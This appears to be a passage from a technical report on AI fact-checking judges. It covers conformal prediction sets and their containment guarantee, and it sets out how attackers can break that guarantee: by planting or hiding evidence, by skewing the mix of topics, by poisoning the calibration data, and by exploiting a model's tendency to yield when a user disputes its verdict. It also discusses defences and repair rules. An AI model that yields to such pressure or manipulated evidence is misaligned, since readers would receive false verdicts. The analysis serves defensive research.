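An attacker who can cause an "uncertain" verdict can just as easily cause the reason given for it. Hiding a source makes "evidence missing" true of the packet, and planting a contrary article makes "sources conflict" true. The reason labels would still help the operator, because a sudden rise in one reason on one topic suggests what kind of tampering to look for.

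### A set of verdicts with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of verdicts, such as {false} or {true, false}, and guarantees that a chosen share of these sets, say 90%, will contain the right one. Papers on the method call this share "coverage", but "containment rate" is clearer because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of claims that receive a decisive verdict.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which needs a judge that gives probabilities and a collection of labelled claims that it was not trained on:

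1. Give each labelled claim a score that is high when the judge did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct verdict.
2. Sort the *N* scores from lowest to highest. For a containment rate of 1 − *α*, take the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new claim, calculate the score that each possible verdict would have if it were correct, and put every verdict at or below the cut-off in the set.

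With 99 labelled claims and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every verdict to which the judge assigns a probability of at least 20%. When the judge assigns 95% to "false", the set is {false}. When it assigns 65% to "false" and 35% to "true", the set is {true, false}, which counts as an abstention. With only eight labelled claims, the cut-off would be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so every set would contain every verdict.

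*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a set with several labels as uncertainty, a set with one label as confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify. The last interpretation doesn't always hold with the score used here. If the cut-off were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 60% to be included, so a claim split 55% to 45% would get an empty set even if the input was not unusual.

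The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so more than 10% of the single verdicts can be wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain both verdicts. Those 60 must include the correct one, so if ten sets miss it, all ten are among the 40 that contain a single verdict. A reader who sees only these 40 verdicts then finds 25% of them wrong, even though the guarantee holds.

The rate is also an average over all claims, so the rate for some topics can be much lower. If 80% of a service's claims are on ordinary topics with a containment rate of 97.5%, and 20% are political with a rate of 60%, the average is 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* adjusts the method to reduce such differences between topics. In a test on text about inventions and landmarks, both the standard and adjusted methods met the target on average, but only the adjusted one came close to it in each category.

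*Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026) applied the method to more than 10,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and January 2026. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, chose among the site's six ratings. When the models were given PolitiFact's article on the claim, the sets were small enough to help a human fact-checker. Without the article, sets with a 90% containment rate usually included both true and false ratings.

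In the second result, the models could meet the target only by leaving most claims open, which a forced choice would have hidden. The first result has the same limitation as the earlier test with PolitiFact summaries, because the article already argues for the right rating. Neither result shows how large the sets would be for a judge that searches for evidence on a new claim.

### How an attacker breaks the guarantee

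The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new claims and the labelled ones are so alike that shuffling them together would make no difference. An attacker breaks this assumption, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee then no longer holds.

An attacker could lower the average containment rate without tampering with evidence. In the example with two topics, submitting political claims until they made up 60% of the total would reduce the average from 90% to 75%, even though the judge treated every claim as before.

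An attacker who alters inputs can try to push the right verdict out of the set, which resembles forcing a wrong verdict. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) distinguishes this from tampering with the labelled collection, which spoils the cut-off for every later claim. The attacker can also try to make the sets larger, a goal that *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) states explicitly. When there are only two verdicts, a larger set means the fact-checker abstains, but the guarantee still holds because a set with every verdict always contains the right one.

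*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested strong attacks on image classifiers that had 10 or 100 possible labels and no special training against attacks. The sets produced by three conformal methods still contained the correct label at good rates, but they grew to include nearly every label. A fact-checker with such large sets would abstain on almost every claim and still pass an audit of its guarantee.

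*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that social conformity, a language model's tendency to go along with others, can break a guarantee based on labelled examples that involved no social pressure. A user who disputes the verdict, as in the *Jagged Judges* experiments, might break the guarantee in this way.

The usual defence is to enlarge the sets in advance, which makes some easy claims uncertain even when nobody attacks. Suppose a verdict needs a probability of 20% to be included, and the operator wants to withstand any shift in log-odds of up to 2. The set then has to include every verdict that such a shift could have pushed below 20%, so the cut-off drops to about 3.3%. A claim that the judge considers 95% likely to be false now gets {true, false} instead of just {false}, because "true" still has a probability of 5%.

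Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that calculating the cut-off from deliberately attacked examples could keep the containment rate close to its target over a range of attack strengths. Training the classifier on attacked examples also made the sets smaller. The operator still has to guess roughly how strong the attacks will be.

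*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, suggests combining conformal prediction with formal verification. Formal verification proves that a system behaves correctly for every input change on a specified list. An operator might use it for invisible character changes, which are easy to list, and use conformal prediction for claims where the changes can't be listed. Neither method would cover a new kind of planted article.

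### Repairing a reply that contradicts itself

Some abstentions come from validation rules that replace a judge's contradictory reply with NEI, as in the Labor Day case. A system could instead take the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages. If the judge marks every relevant passage as refuting the claim but enters "supported", it would change the verdict to "refuted".

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* calculated how this repair would have affected the saved replies of ten judges, but did not run it in a live system. The replies contained 27 such contradictions, and the repaired verdict would have matched the reference label in 19. Most of the benefit came from one family of models.

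| Judges | Contradictory replies | Repair gives the reference label | Repair gives another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| The other seven | 13 | 5 | 8 |

(The last row follows by subtraction.)

The Qwen models seem to go wrong when filling in the verdict field, and the repair is clearly worth testing on them. For the other models, it would have replaced 13 abstentions with five correct verdicts and eight wrong ones, which is an improvement only if an abstention does at least 62% as much harm as an error. That threshold would be higher if NEI was the right label for some of the eight. These counts are small, and several judges may have had trouble with the same claim, so an operator should measure the repair on its own model before relying on it.

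Repair also gives whoever controls the passages more influence over the verdict. If an attacker fills the packet with false passages against a true claim, a judge may still correctly enter "supported" from its own knowledge. The existing rule would then make the system abstain because the verdict contradicts the passages, but repair would change the verdict to "refuted" and publish it. A safer version might repair a verdict only when the passages come from independent sources, or call the judge a second time to resolve the contradiction.

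### What the judge returns and what readers see

An operator can limit the judge's answers, the published answers or both. These choices have different effects on a doubtful claim.

| The judge may return | Readers may see | What happens to a doubtful claim |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | True or false | The service publishes a guess |
| True or false, with a confidence score | True, false or "unverified" | Readers see "unverified", and the operator keeps the guess on file |
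| True, false or uncertain | True or false | The service publishes nothing until a person decides |
| True, false or uncertain, with a reason | True, false or uncertain, with the reason | Readers see that the claim is open, and why |

If the quota of five abstentions applies to the judge, it has to guess on 15 of the 20 claims, and the service publishes those guesses. If the quota applies only to what readers see, the judge can still mark all 20 claims as uncertain, but human reviewers have to settle 15 of them before publication. That delay would satisfy an attacker who only wants to hold up a warning, but one who wants a rumour certified as true would gain nothing unless a reviewer made a mistake.

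Keeping a forced verdict on file also lets the operator count how many abstentions withheld a correct verdict and how many prevented an error, once the right answers are known. It can also show when a model loses confidence on one topic without becoming less accurate. Neither check requires running the model again, which could change the verdicts.
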